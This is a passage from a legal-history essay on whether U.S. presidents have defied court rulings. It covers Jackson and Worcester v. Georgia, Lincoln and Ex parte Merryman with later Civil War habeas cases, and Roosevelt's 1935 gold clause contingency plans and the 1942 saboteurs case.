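Congress did not let the justices award "execution" the first time they reversed a state court in a case. Execution was an order to an officer to carry out the judgment, for instance by opening a cell. Section 24 of the Judiciary Act required the justices to send a mandate to the lower court instead. Section 25 made an exception for state cases, but only if the case had "been once remanded before". The justices therefore had to give the Georgia court a chance to comply. If it refused and the missionaries brought the case back, the justices could award execution.

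Congress had also closed off the other ways a federal court might have freed the prisoners. Section 14 kept federal judges from issuing habeas corpus, which orders a jailer to produce a prisoner and justify the detention, for nearly all state prisoners. Section 13 allowed the Court to issue mandamus only to courts and officers "under the authority of the United States". This excluded Georgia's judges and prison keepers, but not Postmaster General Kendall, a federal officer who received his mandamus in 1837.

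The missionaries also had to wait because the Court went into recess soon after its ruling. According to a note in an edition of the *Judiciary Act of 1789* (2021), Congress had fixed the second Monday in January as the start of the Court's annual session, so the justices would not meet again until 14 January 1833. Until then, the Court could not give the missionaries anything stronger than the mandate Georgia had already rejected.

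If the case had returned to the Court in January 1833, the Court would probably have sent an order of execution to the federal marshal in Georgia. The marshal could call on people for assistance, but Georgia had used its militia to arrest the missionaries and might have used it again to keep them. Nobody would have needed to ask Jackson for soldiers unless that happened. According to the Federal Judicial Center, presidents have had statutory power in some form since 1795 to use military force when defiance makes it impracticable to enforce federal law in the ordinary way. But in March 1832 no marshal had an order to serve, so Jackson had no occasion to send soldiers.

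### What Jackson said

The famous sentence first appeared in 1864, nineteen years after Jackson's death, in *The American Conflict*, a history of the Civil War by the newspaper publisher Horace Greeley. Greeley named as his source George Briggs, a Massachusetts congressman in 1832.

The main reason to doubt the quotation is that the only evidence for it is a second-hand recollection published 32 years later. The constitutional historian Paul Finkelman (2025), in *Presidents, Adverse Supreme Court Rulings, and Respect for the Rule of Law*, considers it invented, pointing out that Greeley was a 21-year-old printer in 1832 and very unlikely to have met the president. This does not settle much, because Greeley claimed to have the story from Briggs. The legal scholar Vladeck, in *What Really Happened in Worcester v. Georgia?*, argues that the remark would have made no sense because neither Jackson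 nor the federal government was a party to the case, though a president does not have to be a party to taunt a court about its weakness.

On 7 April 1832, three weeks after the Georgia court's refusal, Jackson wrote to his friend John Coffee that the decision "has fell still born" and that the justices had found they "cannot coerce Georgia to yield to its mandate". This was a fairly accurate account of the Court's position, and Jackson does not seem to have minded that the Court could not enforce its ruling.

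Newspapers attributed stronger language to Jackson. On 9 March the *New York Daily Advertiser* reported his claim that he had as much right to give the Court orders as it had to make him execute its decision. Philadelphia's *United States Gazette* reported that he would not help carry out the judgment. A Virginia politician, David Campbell, described a private conversation in which Jackson joked about sending the Massachusetts militia to enforce it, because he blamed Northern partisans for the ruling. These reports are all second-hand, and Jackson's opponents were looking for material to use against him in that year's election. But the reports are consistent with one another and with the letter to Coffee.

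### How the missionaries got out

Lumpkin refused the missionaries an unconditional pardon. On 6 November he promised Georgia's legislature "the most prompt and determined resistance" to the Court. Jackson's secretary of war, Lewis Cass, was meanwhile pressing the Cherokee to sign a treaty moving them west, which would have left the ruling with little practical effect. That autumn Marshall wrote that "our Constitution cannot last", according to the encyclopedia article *Cherokee Indian Cases*.

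On 24 November, South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders, a step known as nullification. Jackson replied on 10 December with a proclamation threatening force. He now wanted the Georgia dispute settled, because he did not want Georgia to join South Carolina and because Georgia's defiance of federal authority had become embarrassing. Cass, Vice President-elect Martin Van Buren and other allies urged Lumpkin to free the missionaries.

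Lumpkin wanted Worcester and Butler to ask for a pardon and admit that they had broken the law, although the Supreme Court had held that law void. They refused at first and planned to go back to the Court in January. But according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, the governor, their own lawyers and the American Board, the missionary society that had sponsored Worcester, put them under intense pressure. Politicians warned them that the Cherokee would suffer if Georgia followed South Carolina towards secession.

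Georgia repealed the licence law on 22 December. On 8 January 1833 the missionaries asked for their release without admitting any offence. Lumpkin found the wording insulting to the state, so they sent a new letter the next day appealing to its "magnanimity". He ordered their release on 14 January, the day the Supreme Court's new term was due to begin. Most accounts call this a pardon, although Lumpkin issued a general proclamation rather than a formal pardon. The missionaries later explained that their circumstances had changed but their views had not. Two days after the release, Jackson asked Congress for military powers to use against South Carolina.

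### Whether Jackson defied the Court

Finkelman concludes that Jackson did not defy the Court, because Marshall's decision was directed at a Georgia judge and nobody asked the president to enforce it. Finkelman is right about the judgment but too generous in calling Jackson "the central figure in implementing" the ruling. Jackson wanted the men released to isolate South Carolina, and they got out by asking for mercy from a state that had no right to hold them. Georgia never accepted the Court's decision and went on seizing and redistributing Cherokee land.

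Berutti takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that Jackson refused to execute the Court's mandate and so failed in his constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. He warns that a president who can do that can in effect veto the Court's reading of the Constitution. DocsTeach likewise blames the ruling's failure on the executive's decision not to enforce it. Both accounts give too little weight to the fact that the Court had sent its mandate to Georgia and had not yet ordered enforcement.

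A stronger case against Jackson rests on the treaties. The United States had promised to protect Cherokee land from its own citizens, and a president could act on that promise without waiting for a court. John Quincy Adams had threatened to send troops when Georgia surveyed Indian land in 1827, but Jackson had made it clear since 1829 that he would not oppose the state. He was arguably failing to carry out federal law, which mattered more to the Cherokee than the fate of two missionaries, but he was not disobeying a court order.

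The removal of the Cherokee did not violate the judgment either. Marshall had ruled that Georgia could not govern them and that only the federal government could deal with them, and the federal government wanted them removed. In December 1835 a few Cherokee with no authority from their nation signed a removal treaty, over the protests of most of the others. Thousands died on the forced journey west in 1838, known as the Trail of Tears. Jackson had called for the removal policy, and the treaty was signed during his presidency, though Finkelman attributes the removal to Van Buren, who was president by 1838.

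### A judgment with no federal officer to carry it out

Jackson could let the ruling fail by doing nothing, so he never had to tell a federal officer to disobey the Court, and no federal official had to refuse, resign or hope for a pardon. A judgment like this depends on the losing side being willing to obey or afraid that the president will step in. Georgia was neither in 1832, and it released the missionaries only after Jackson had his own reasons for wanting them out.

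If Worcester and Butler had held out, the first federal officer to have to choose would probably have been the marshal in Georgia. The Judiciary Act required marshals to swear that they would "faithfully execute all lawful precepts" and to post a $20,000 bond as security. It also made them removable at will, so Jackson could have dismissed the marshal before he reached the prison.

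## Ex parte Merryman and the Civil War, 1861–1866

In May 1861, an army general in Baltimore had to choose between obeying a president and obeying a chief justice, a choice the marshal in Georgia never faced under President Jackson. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general to bring a prisoner to court. The general replied that President Abraham Lincoln had authorised him to suspend such orders, and kept the man in his fort. Lawyers still cite the case, *Ex parte Merryman*, as the one clear instance of a president defying a court. Franklin Roosevelt later looked to Lincoln's example when he prepared to resist the Supreme Court.

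Taney's order was a writ of habeas corpus. The Constitution allows the government to suspend the privilege of the writ during a rebellion or invasion if public safety requires it, but does not specify whether Congress or the president has that power.

### From the arrest to the fort gate

On 19 April 1861, days after the Civil War began, a Baltimore mob attacked Massachusetts soldiers on their way to defend Washington. Saboteurs then destroyed railway bridges and cut the telegraph wires to the capital. Congress was not in session. On 27 April Lincoln authorised the army's commander, Winfield Scott, to suspend habeas corpus between Philadelphia and Washington, but he did not announce this to the public or the courts.

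The army suspected John Merryman, a planter and county politician, of helping to destroy the bridges as an officer in a secessionist militia. At about two in the morning on Saturday 25 May, soldiers took him from his bed to Fort McHenry, in Baltimore. His lawyers went to Taney in Washington rather than to the local federal judge, William Giles. The fort's commander had recently ignored a writ from Giles in another case.

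Taney ordered General George Cadwalader, whose military district included the fort, to appear in Baltimore with Merryman at eleven on Monday morning and explain the detention. The marshal served the writ at five on Sunday afternoon, which gave Cadwalader eighteen hours to prepare a defence.

Cadwalader sent a Colonel Lee with a letter, which appears in *Ex parte Merryman* (Circuit Court, D. Maryland). He wrote that other officers had arrested Merryman without his knowledge, on the orders of a general in Pennsylvania. He added that the president had authorised him to suspend the writ and that, under his instructions, any errors should be "on the side of the safety of the country". He asked Taney to wait until he heard from Lincoln. When Taney asked Lee whether he had brought Merryman, Lee said his only instructions were to deliver the letter.

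Taney refused to wait and issued an attachment for contempt, which ordered the marshal, Washington Bonifant, to seize Cadwalader and bring him to court by noon on Tuesday. Bonifant went to the fort that morning and sent in his name from the outer gate. He reported that a messenger came back and said "that there was no answer to my card". Nobody let Bonifant in.

Army headquarters wrote to Cadwalader the same day, telling him on the president's authority to keep Merryman in custody, but there is no evidence that he had the letter before Bonifant arrived. Kleinman (2026), in *Ex parte Merryman Revisited*, points out that Bonifant did not say who had turned him away or whether Cadwalader received his message.

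Taney told the court that a marshal could summon citizens to help him seize a man, but he excused Marshal Bonifant from trying because the garrison was obviously stronger than any force Bonifant could raise.

### Taney's opinion

Taney filed a written opinion on 1 June. His main argument was that the suspension clause is in Article I of the Constitution, which deals with Congress, while the article on the presidency mentions no such power. He added that Jefferson had asked Congress to suspend the writ in 1807, during the alarm over Aaron Burr's conspiracy, and had claimed no power to do it himself. John Marshall had written in the same year that suspension was for the legislature to decide. In England only Parliament could suspend the writ.

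Taney also objected to how Lincoln had used the power, which was to let a military officer decide for himself whether to obey a judge. The army had bypassed a working court system in which the district judge, prosecutor and marshal all lived within a few miles of Merryman's house.

Taney read the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed as a duty to help the courts when somebody resists them, acting "in subordination to judicial authority." But he did not order anyone to free Merryman. He wrote that he had met "a force too strong for me to overcome" and that Cadwalader might have misunderstood the instructions he had been given. He told the clerk to send the papers to Lincoln, who could decide how to make people respect the court's process.

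Merryman stayed in the fort until July, when a grand jury indicted him for treason and he was freed on bail. Taney, as the senior judge on the circuit, repeatedly postponed the Maryland treason trials, and prosecutors dropped the case against Merryman in 1867.

### Lincoln's defence and the Bates opinion

Lincoln answered Taney indirectly, in his message to Congress of 4 July 1861. He argued that the Constitution did not say who could suspend the writ, and that the framers had written the clause for emergencies. They could not have meant the danger to run its course until Congress met, since a rebellion might prevent it from meeting. Lincoln also asked whether he should let "all the laws, but one" go unexecuted, and the government collapse, to avoid breaking that one. He did not concede that he had broken it. This second argument goes much further than the first, because it would excuse a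 president who knew he was acting illegally.

Attorney General Edward Bates issued a formal opinion the next day. He concluded that the president could arrest people suspected of helping the rebels and could then refuse to obey a writ of habeas corpus for them. He reasoned that the president had a duty to suppress the rebellion and had to choose the means. In his view, the courts were the president's equals, so no judge could summon him to justify a political decision. He also argued that an officer such as Cadwalader held prisoners as the president's agent, so a judge who reviewed the detention would be reviewing the president.

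Bates conceded that only Congress could take away the courts' general power to issue the writ, but he argued that the president could deny its benefit to people arrested for aiding the rebellion.

The Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim from Amos Kendall in 1838, but it had left officers' political duties outside judges' control, and Bates classed the detentions as political. This was a strained reading, because Marshall's test in Marbury v. Madison depended on whether an individual's rights were at stake, and the detentions deprived people of their personal liberty.

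Finkelman thinks Taney's position was no better, because Taney never explained how Congress could have acted in April, when it was not sitting and saboteurs were cutting the railways its members needed. This is a good defence of what Lincoln did in the spring, but a weaker one of what he did after Congress met on 4 July. Congress adjourned in August without passing any law on habeas corpus. Most lawyers now agree with Taney that only Congress can suspend the writ, though the Supreme Court has never directly decided the question.

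### Whether there was an order to defy

In the usual account, Taney ordered Merryman's release and Lincoln ignored him. Yoo (2009) wrote that a federal court had ordered the prisoner's release, and the Federal Judicial Center lists the case among Supreme Court rulings that presidents did not enforce. Justice Sonia Sotomayor said in a 2022 lecture that presidents had ignored the Court only twice, and gave Jackson and Lincoln as examples.

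The legal scholar Seth Barrett Tillman has long disputed this. In *Ex Parte Merryman* (2015), he showed that no release order exists. Taney said from the bench that Merryman was "entitled to be set at liberty", which probably explains the confusion, but the final order was addressed to the court's own clerk. Lincoln was not a party to the case and had no chance to be heard. Tillman found no record that Lincoln knew of the case before 30 May, when Maryland's federal prosecutor came to consult him.

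Taney acted alone in *Merryman*, under a 1789 statute that let individual justices issue writs of habeas corpus, so it was not a Supreme Court case. He signed as chief justice but sat in the circuit court's room and filed his opinion with its clerk. Tillman (2024), in *What Court (if any) Decided Ex parte Merryman?*, lists dozens of judges and scholars who disagree about which court decided the case, including several who have given inconsistent answers.

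Tillman is right that nobody defied a release order, but Finkelman goes too far when he says that Taney did not order Cadwalader to do anything. Taney's writ ordered the general to come to court with Merryman. Cadwalader received and understood the writ, but he did not appear or bring Merryman.

The argument that Lincoln did not defy the writ because he was not a party is also weak. A writ of habeas corpus always goes to the jailer, so by that reasoning no president could ever defy one. Lincoln had authorised his officers to suspend habeas corpus, and he stood by that decision once he knew how Cadwalader had used it. Cadwalader's refusal was defiance if the writ bound him, which depends on whether Lincoln's suspension was valid. Cadwalader was given a short deadline and asked for more time. Both facts count in his favour, but neither released him from the writ.

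### Paulsen, Baude and the duty to obey judgments

In a 1993 article, Michael Stokes Paulsen argued that presidents may decline to execute court judgments, which he called the "Merryman power." Marshall had reasoned in Marbury v. Madison that a court will not apply an unconstitutional statute because the Constitution is the higher law. Paulsen extends this reasoning to presidents, who also swear an oath to the Constitution. He argues that if presidents had to carry out every judgment, judges could defeat any presidential interpretation by turning their own into an order. He regards the courts' dependence on the executive for enforcement as a deliberate check on them. He expects presidents to use the power sparingly, since Congress can impeach them and voters can remove them.

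There is little precedent for such a power. In a 1993 reply, Thomas Merrill wrote that he knew of no other president who had claimed a right to disregard a judgment because he disagreed with its legal basis. Steven Calabresi wrote in 1999 that no president except Lincoln had openly refused to execute a judgment, and that Lincoln did so "in the very unusual climate of the Spring of 1861". If Tillman is right, even that example involved no final judgment against the executive. Lincoln said that the Constitution let him suspend the writ of habeas corpus during a rebellion. He did not claim a general power to overrule courts.

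Others have defended Lincoln without accepting Paulsen's theory. Christopher Eisgruber thought Lincoln may have been right to defy Taney because a skilled agitator was dangerous during a rebellion. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 2003 that officials must obey even mistaken orders, and in 2006 that Lincoln had been as right to disobey the law as Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr. were. Unlike King, who went to jail for marching in Birmingham, Lincoln could not have been jailed, and neither, as it turned out, could Cadwalader.

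William Baude's narrower exception, for courts that lack jurisdiction, might cover Cadwalader. If a valid suspension takes away a judge's power to inquire into a detention, then Taney had no authority over Cadwalader, who was not bound by the writ.

But Taney's jurisdiction would then depend on whether Lincoln could suspend the writ, which was the question Taney had to decide. An officer could escape any habeas order by saying that the president had suspended the writ, and no court could check the claim. The Supreme Court largely resolved this problem in 1866 in *Ex parte Milligan*, which held that a court can still issue the writ during a suspension. The jailer must answer it, and the court then decides from his answer whether the prisoner's case can go any further. On that view, Taney was entitled to demand an answer from Cadwalader and to rule on it.

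### Judge Merrick's writ

Other judges were careful to avoid a confrontation like Taney's. In New York later in 1861, Judge Samuel Betts said he would follow Taney's ruling but declined to act on the writ before him. In 1863, Wisconsin's chief justice, Luther Dixon, found that a general had no good reason to hold a prisoner, but he put off ordering the general's arrest because he feared a clash with the army.

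Judge William Merrick of the federal circuit court in Washington was less cautious. His court was the one that had made Kendall credit the mail contractors in 1838. In October 1861 a father asked the court to release his underage son from the army, and Merrick issued a writ to General Andrew Porter, who ran the capital's military police. Porter arrested the lawyer who delivered it, and soldiers stood guard at Merrick's house.

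Merrick's two colleagues, one of whom, James Morsell, had also sat in Kendall's case, ordered Porter to explain why they should not hold him in contempt. The deputy marshal responsible for serving the order told them he had not done so because Lincoln had instructed him not to. Lincoln had also told him to report that the writ was suspended for soldiers in the District of Columbia. The judges protested that this was unconstitutional but accepted that neither they nor the deputy could do anything about it.

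This episode is better evidence against Lincoln than Merryman's case. He directly instructed an officer whose job was to serve the court, and so stopped a contempt proceeding before it reached the general. Tillman (2019) suggests in *Merryman Redux* that Lincoln would have been guilty of "blatant defiance" if he had ordered the army to arrest Taney for his opinion. Posting a guard at a judge's door comes close to arresting him.

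The deputy told the court what he had done and who had told him to, and neither side seems to have punished him. But in March 1863 Congress abolished the judges' court and replaced it with a new one, and Lincoln appointed all of its members.

### The Habeas Corpus Act of 1863

Officers who obeyed Lincoln could still be sued. Captain Little had paid damages for following a president's unlawful instructions in the 1790s, and under the same rule, any officer who had locked up a civilian risked liability. Merryman sued Cadwalader for false imprisonment.

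On 3 March 1863 Congress passed the Habeas Corpus Act, which made an order from the president, or under his authority, a defence to any civil suit or criminal prosecution over an arrest, search or imprisonment during the rebellion. The defence covered both past and future acts, and officers sued in a state court could move the case to a federal one. Merryman dropped his suit in 1864.

The act also authorised the president to suspend the writ anywhere in the country. An officer served with a writ no longer had to produce the prisoner if he certified under oath that he was holding him by the president's authority. The judge then had to stop the proceedings. Cadwalader had improvised much the same answer in 1861. Congress did not say whether it was giving the president a new power or recognising one he already had, so both Taney's supporters and Lincoln's could accept the wording.

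In return, Congress required the administration to give the federal courts lists of the civilians it was holding in states where those courts still operated. If a grand jury ended its session without indicting a prisoner, the judge had to order his release. A presidential order could protect an officer who made an arrest, but refusing to obey the judge's release order was a crime punishable by at least six months in jail and a fine of at least $500.

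### General Hancock and Mary Surratt

After Lincoln's assassination in April 1865, a military commission convicted Mary Surratt of conspiring with his killers, and President Andrew Johnson approved her execution for 7 July. Before dawn that day her lawyers woke Judge Andrew Wylie, whom Lincoln had appointed to the new court in Washington. Wylie signed a writ ordering General Winfield Scott Hancock, who had custody of her, to bring her to court at ten that morning. One of the lawyers later recalled Wylie saying that he might go to prison for signing it.

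Johnson wrote an order on the writ, declaring it suspended and directing Hancock to go ahead with the execution. Hancock went to court late that morning with the attorney general but without Surratt. He answered that he held her under the president's order and therefore would not produce her. Wylie said he had no power to take the matter further, and soldiers hanged her early that afternoon.

Hancock was in a stronger legal position than Cadwalader. He showed Judge Wylie a written order for that particular case and could rely on an act of Congress. He also came in person and treated the judge with respect. None of this helped Surratt. The lawfulness of the commission that had sentenced her was still in doubt, and after her execution nobody could correct a mistake.

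### Milligan's release

In October 1864 soldiers in Indiana arrested Lambdin Milligan, a lawyer whom the army accused of plotting an armed uprising for the Confederacy. A military commission sentenced him to hang, although Indiana was not a battlefield and its civilian courts were open. A federal grand jury had met in Indianapolis after his arrest and adjourned without indicting him. In May 1865, days before his scheduled execution, he asked the federal court there to free him under the 1863 act. The two judges disagreed and sent the case to the Supreme Court. Johnson commuted the sentence to life imprisonment.

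The Supreme Court ruled for Milligan on 3 April 1866 and published its reasons that December. All nine justices agreed that the commission had no authority to try him and that the 1863 act entitled him to release. Five of them held that even Congress could not have authorised such a trial where the civilian courts were open. The other four thought Congress could have authorised one but had not. Johnson, according to Finkelman, believed Milligan belonged in prison, but he complied, and Milligan went free that April.

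Johnson had much less reason to resist than Lincoln had in 1861. The full Court had heard argument from the government's lawyers, and a statute required officers to release prisoners like Milligan. The order also came after the war, too late to affect it, and Milligan had already spent eighteen months in custody.

Milligan later sued General Alvin Hovey, who had ordered his arrest, and others involved in his trial and imprisonment. In 1871 a jury found in his favour and awarded him five dollars.

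## Roosevelt's preparations to defy the Supreme Court, 1935 and 1942

On 10 January 1935, President Franklin Roosevelt told Treasury officials that he could not accept a Supreme Court ruling against his gold policy. The Court was hearing argument on the policy that week, and the justices' questions had been hostile. Over the next five weeks the administration prepared a proclamation, a message to Congress and a radio speech in case it lost. The administration won by one vote and needed none of them. In 1942 Roosevelt told his attorney general that he would not hand over captured German saboteurs to any court, and a warning of this reached the justices before they ruled.

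### The price of a gold dollar

A gold clause was a promise to repay a debt in gold coin of a fixed weight, or in enough paper money to match the gold's value. Lenders wanted it because a government can make paper money worth less. In its ruling on private debts, the U.S. Supreme Court described such clauses as a measure of value that protected creditors from repayment in depreciated currency. Railroads, other companies, and the federal government put gold clauses in their bonds.

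Roosevelt took the country off the gold standard in 1933 to stop the fall in prices that was ruining farmers and other debtors. On 5 June Congress cancelled the gold clauses, allowing debtors to pay dollar for dollar in any legal money. Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin (2015), in *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933*, treat cancelling the clauses in Treasury bonds as a unilateral restructuring of the national debt. In January 1934 Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce, so a borrower who had promised one dollar in gold would now need $1.69 in paper to keep the promise.

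Vladeck's *178. The Gold Clause Cases* quotes an estimate by the political scientist David Glick that more than $100 billion of the roughly $168 billion of debt in the country contained gold clauses. An extra 69 cents on each of those dollars would come to about $69 billion. The federal government had about $12 billion of gold-clause bonds outstanding when the case was argued, so it would have owed roughly $8 billion more. Private borrowers were in greater danger, because a railroad that collected its fares in new dollars would have had to pay its bondholders the old gold value of each dollar it owed.

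### The plan for losing

Roosevelt's guests on 10 January were Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, his general counsel Herman Oliphant, the economist George Haas and Robert Jackson, the chief lawyer at the Bureau of Internal Revenue. Jackson later wrote that "outright defiance of the Court was possible". The Jackson List's *White House Discussion of the Possibility of Losing in the Supreme Court* (2025) notes that Jackson did not say who had suggested it or how seriously. The group also discussed adding justices to the Court. Jackson had been reading about President Ulysses Grant, whose two appointments in 1870 had helped reverse a ruling against paper money.

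Attorney General Homer Cummings, who had just argued the cases, raised two options with the cabinet the next day. Congress could quickly take away bondholders' right to sue for the difference, or it could enlarge the Court at once to give the government a majority. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes noted both in his diary and approved of the second.

When Roosevelt asked Jackson for advice, Jackson had suggested the more lawyerly idea of taking away the right to sue. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress had given that consent for contract claims and could withdraw it. The Treasury would still owe bondholders the extra money, but no court could order it to pay.

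*The Origins of Franklin D. Roosevelt's "Court-Packing" Plan* (Leuchtenburg, 1966) describes the documents that followed, including a message asking Congress to end the right to sue for more than a bond's face value and a proclamation of national emergency. For ninety days, the proclamation would have forbidden payment on any contract except at the new rate of $35 an ounce of gold, so that debtors could go on paying in devalued dollars. The index to Morgenthau's *Diary, Book 3* (1935) also lists a bill to amend the Judicial Code, the statute governing the federal courts. Who wrote each document is unclear, but Morgenthau, Oliphant and three other financial officials made plans together on 21 January.

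According to *Compelled to look beyond* (Rauchway, 2024), Roosevelt himself suggested that people be allowed to redeem paper money for gold at a Federal Reserve teller's window but not to take the gold out of the building. They would have had to change it back into paper before they could spend it.

### The undelivered speech

Roosevelt planned to explain himself to the country by radio on the evening of the ruling, and he worked on the argument personally. Swann Galleries' *Lincoln Repudiated the Gold Clause* describes notes in his handwriting on both sides of two dinner place cards, one of them his own.

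Most of the speech was about the damage that enforcing the ruling would do: "unconscionable" profits for investors, bankruptcy for almost every railroad, defaults by states and cities, and foreclosures on farms and homes. Roosevelt planned to follow this with Abraham Lincoln's warning, from his first inaugural address, that the people would cease to rule themselves if the Court could irrevocably settle national policy in a private lawsuit. He would say that neither he nor Congress could "stand idly by", and promise immediate steps "by proclamation and by message to the Congress".

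His conclusion was more radical than his proposed legislation. He planned to say that the justices had decided "in accordance with the letter of the law as they saw it", but that he was "compelled to look beyond the letter of the law to the spirit". Lincoln had insisted in 1861 that the Constitution let him suspend habeas corpus, but Roosevelt came close to conceding that the Court might have the better legal argument and claiming that the emergency mattered more. Gerard Magliocca's article on the cases, whose abstract appears in Legal History Blog's *Magliocca on the Gold Clause Cases* (2010), treats them as a study in what officials do when the rule of law and necessity conflict.

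On 13 February Roosevelt showed the statement to Morgenthau over lunch. Joseph Kennedy, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had told him it was so strong that the country would "burn Supreme Court in effigy".

### Morgenthau's objection

The only recorded quarrel among Roosevelt's advisers was about the markets. On 14 January Roosevelt told Morgenthau and Cummings that he wanted things "kept unsettled" until the Court ruled. He hoped that financial alarm would make the public demand action if he lost. Morgenthau objected that the recovery was fragile and that panic in the markets could set it back for months. He found the interview "most unpleasant", according to his diary's index.

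Roosevelt's idea required Morgenthau, who ran the Treasury's $2 billion fund for stabilizing the dollar, to do nothing while prices swung. Intervention was already needed on 15 January, when traders rushed to buy dollars because a ruling for the bondholders might restore the dollar's old gold value. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought French francs to halt the rush, apparently on the Treasury's behalf. By then Roosevelt had become conciliatory, and he soon conceded to Morgenthau.

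Morgenthau wanted to protect the economy rather than the Court, and he kept preparing for an adverse ruling. James Landis, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, agreed on 21 January to close every stock exchange if the government lost. Morgenthau wrote a reassuring public statement and had a special telephone connection installed in the Cabinet Room for the day of the decision. None of these men is known to have told Roosevelt that he would have to obey. Jackson and Cummings, the lawyers best placed to tell him, were looking for ways to limit the damage that obeying would do.

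### The ruling in Perry v. United States

On 18 February 1935, the Court upheld the cancellation of gold clauses in private contracts by five votes to four. The case was brought by a man who wanted $38.10 for a $22.50 interest coupon on a railroad bond. The majority reasoned that private contracts had to give way to Congress's power over the currency. By the same margin, the Court rejected a claim by a former holder of gold certificates, who wanted compensation based on the price of gold abroad.

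John Perry's case was harder for the government because the government itself had promised to pay him in gold. He had a $10,000 Liberty Bond from 1918, payable "in United States gold coin of the present standard of value". A dollar then contained 25.8 grains of gold, nine-tenths pure, but after devaluation it equaled only 15 5/21 grains. Perry therefore claimed $16,931.25 in paper money, but the Treasury offered $10,000.

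In *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes agreed with Perry that the government had broken a binding promise. He wrote that Congress could override private contracts that obstructed its control of the currency, but could not use that control to repudiate its own debts. The Constitution let Congress borrow "on the credit of the United States", and he reasoned that a pledge would be worthless if the borrower could withdraw it at will. Hughes added that the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of the public debt confirmed this principle.

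Hughes then refused Perry the money. A claimant could recover only what he had lost, which in Hughes's view depended on what Perry could lawfully have done with gold coins in 1934. He could not have exported them or sold them freely on foreign markets, because Congress had validly banned both. At home, a gold dollar bought the same goods as a paper dollar. Perry had not shown that $10,000 bought less than he was entitled to, so an extra $6,931.25 would be an "unjustified enrichment". Prices had fallen since 1918, and the government had calculated that the sum he wanted would buy 2.87 times as much as the original loan.

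The reasoning about purchasing power has some force, since the clause was meant to protect lenders from a loss in value. But the government had promised gold of a fixed standard, not fixed purchasing power, and its own restrictions reduced the value of the coins to Perry. Magliocca, quoted by Vladeck, objects that Hughes should have measured the difference between what the government promised and what it paid. Law professor Henry Hart wrote in 1935 that the Court had issued few "more baffling pronouncements".

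Eight justices thought the government had broken its promise, but only the four dissenters would have let Perry recover. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone cast the fifth vote against payment without endorsing Hughes's view of the breach. In his separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gold Clause Cases*, he questioned how a promise that nobody could enforce could limit Congress's power over money.

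Roosevelt was relieved. He joked to Kennedy that the nation would never know what a "marvelous radio address" it had missed, and that the stock exchanges would never know how close Kennedy had come to closing them. He wrote to Angus MacLean, who had opened the government's argument in Perry's case, that he shuddered at "the closeness of five to four decisions".

### Congress closes the courts to bondholders

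The government had won, but because Hughes had said that Perry proved no loss, another bondholder could still sue if the dollar lost purchasing power. Roosevelt (1935), in *Message to Congress on Gold Clauses in Government Bonds*, asked Congress on 27 June to withdraw the government's consent to suits over its currency and securities. He called permission to sue "an act of grace" and said that private speculators should not be able to use the courts to disrupt public finance.

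He also proposed letting worried investors exchange their gold-clause bonds for ordinary ones with the same interest rate and maturity, or take the face value in cash with accrued interest. In August, after Roosevelt had won in the Supreme Court, Congress passed a law along these lines that included the central legal measure he had planned in case he lost. It allowed gold-clause suits begun before 1 January 1936 to continue but barred later claims for more than face value.

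### Whether the plan amounted to defiance

In Baude's account, the core of Roosevelt's plan was lawful. A ruling for Perry would have settled only Perry's claim. Other bondholders would have had to sue, and no court would have had jurisdiction to hear them once Congress withdrew its consent to such suits. Baude compares this with Lincoln's view of the Dred Scott decision of 1857, which denied that Black Americans could be citizens. Lincoln accepted that the decision bound the parties but would not treat it as settling the question for everyone else, a position known as nonacquiescence.

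The form of Perry's case also helps Roosevelt. The Court of Claims had sent the justices questions of law to answer before it decided the case, so even an answer in Perry's favour on 18 February would not have required Morgenthau to pay him anything that day. The lower court would first have had to enter a judgment, and Congress would then have had to appropriate the money. Baude thinks Roosevelt might or might not have paid. Refusing to pay that judgment would have been much more serious than fighting off the next ten thousand claims, but there is no sign that Roosevelt had decided to refuse.

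The ninety-day proclamation is harder to defend, and even Baude sees no obvious jurisdictional basis for it. A railroad, unlike the government, had no immunity to invoke for its bonds. If the Court had ruled that Congress could not cancel private gold clauses, and a judge had then ordered a railroad to pay $38.10 for a $22.50 coupon, the proclamation would have forbidden the railroad's treasurer to pay. Roosevelt would have been telling a private citizen to disobey a judgment and threatening him with legal action if he obeyed it.

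Roosevelt's lawyers could have defended even this part of the plan by describing the proclamation as a short delay rather than a cancellation, since in 1934 the same five justices had allowed Minnesota to postpone mortgage foreclosures during the Depression. But Minnesota's legislature had not been delaying compliance with a new Supreme Court ruling. It is also difficult to believe that Roosevelt intended to pay after ninety days, because he planned to say in the speech that he could not let the decision reach its "logical, inescapable conclusion".

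Whittington, in *Gold Clause Cases (1935)*, interprets the plan as dealing with creditors as though the Court had never ruled. That interpretation fits the private debts better than the public ones, for which the administration wanted Congress to change the courts' jurisdiction. Finkelman presents Roosevelt as a president who complied when he lost, as he did when the Court struck down the National Recovery Act in 1935 and his farm programme in 1936. But Finkelman omits the gold clause plan, which shows that Roosevelt's compliance did not reflect a settled belief that he must always obey the Court.

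### The German saboteurs and Biddle's warning

In June 1942, German submarines landed eight men on beaches in New York and Florida with explosives and orders to attack factories and railways. One of them, George Dasch, went to the FBI, and agents soon had all eight in custody. Roosevelt wanted a military trial. Francis Biddle, his attorney general by then, recalled in his memoirs that Roosevelt told him "I won't give them up" and said he would not hand the men to a marshal carrying a writ of habeas corpus.

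On 2 July Roosevelt set up a commission of seven generals to try the saboteurs. He also issued a proclamation closing the civilian courts to enemies who entered the country to commit sabotage. He assigned army lawyers to the defence, including Colonel Kenneth Royall, who thought the proclamation was probably unconstitutional. Royall wrote to Roosevelt, his commander in chief, to say that his clients should be able to go to court. The White House replied that he must decide for himself, and he went ahead with the challenge. Roosevelt did not punish him, and Royall later became secretary of war under President Harry Truman.

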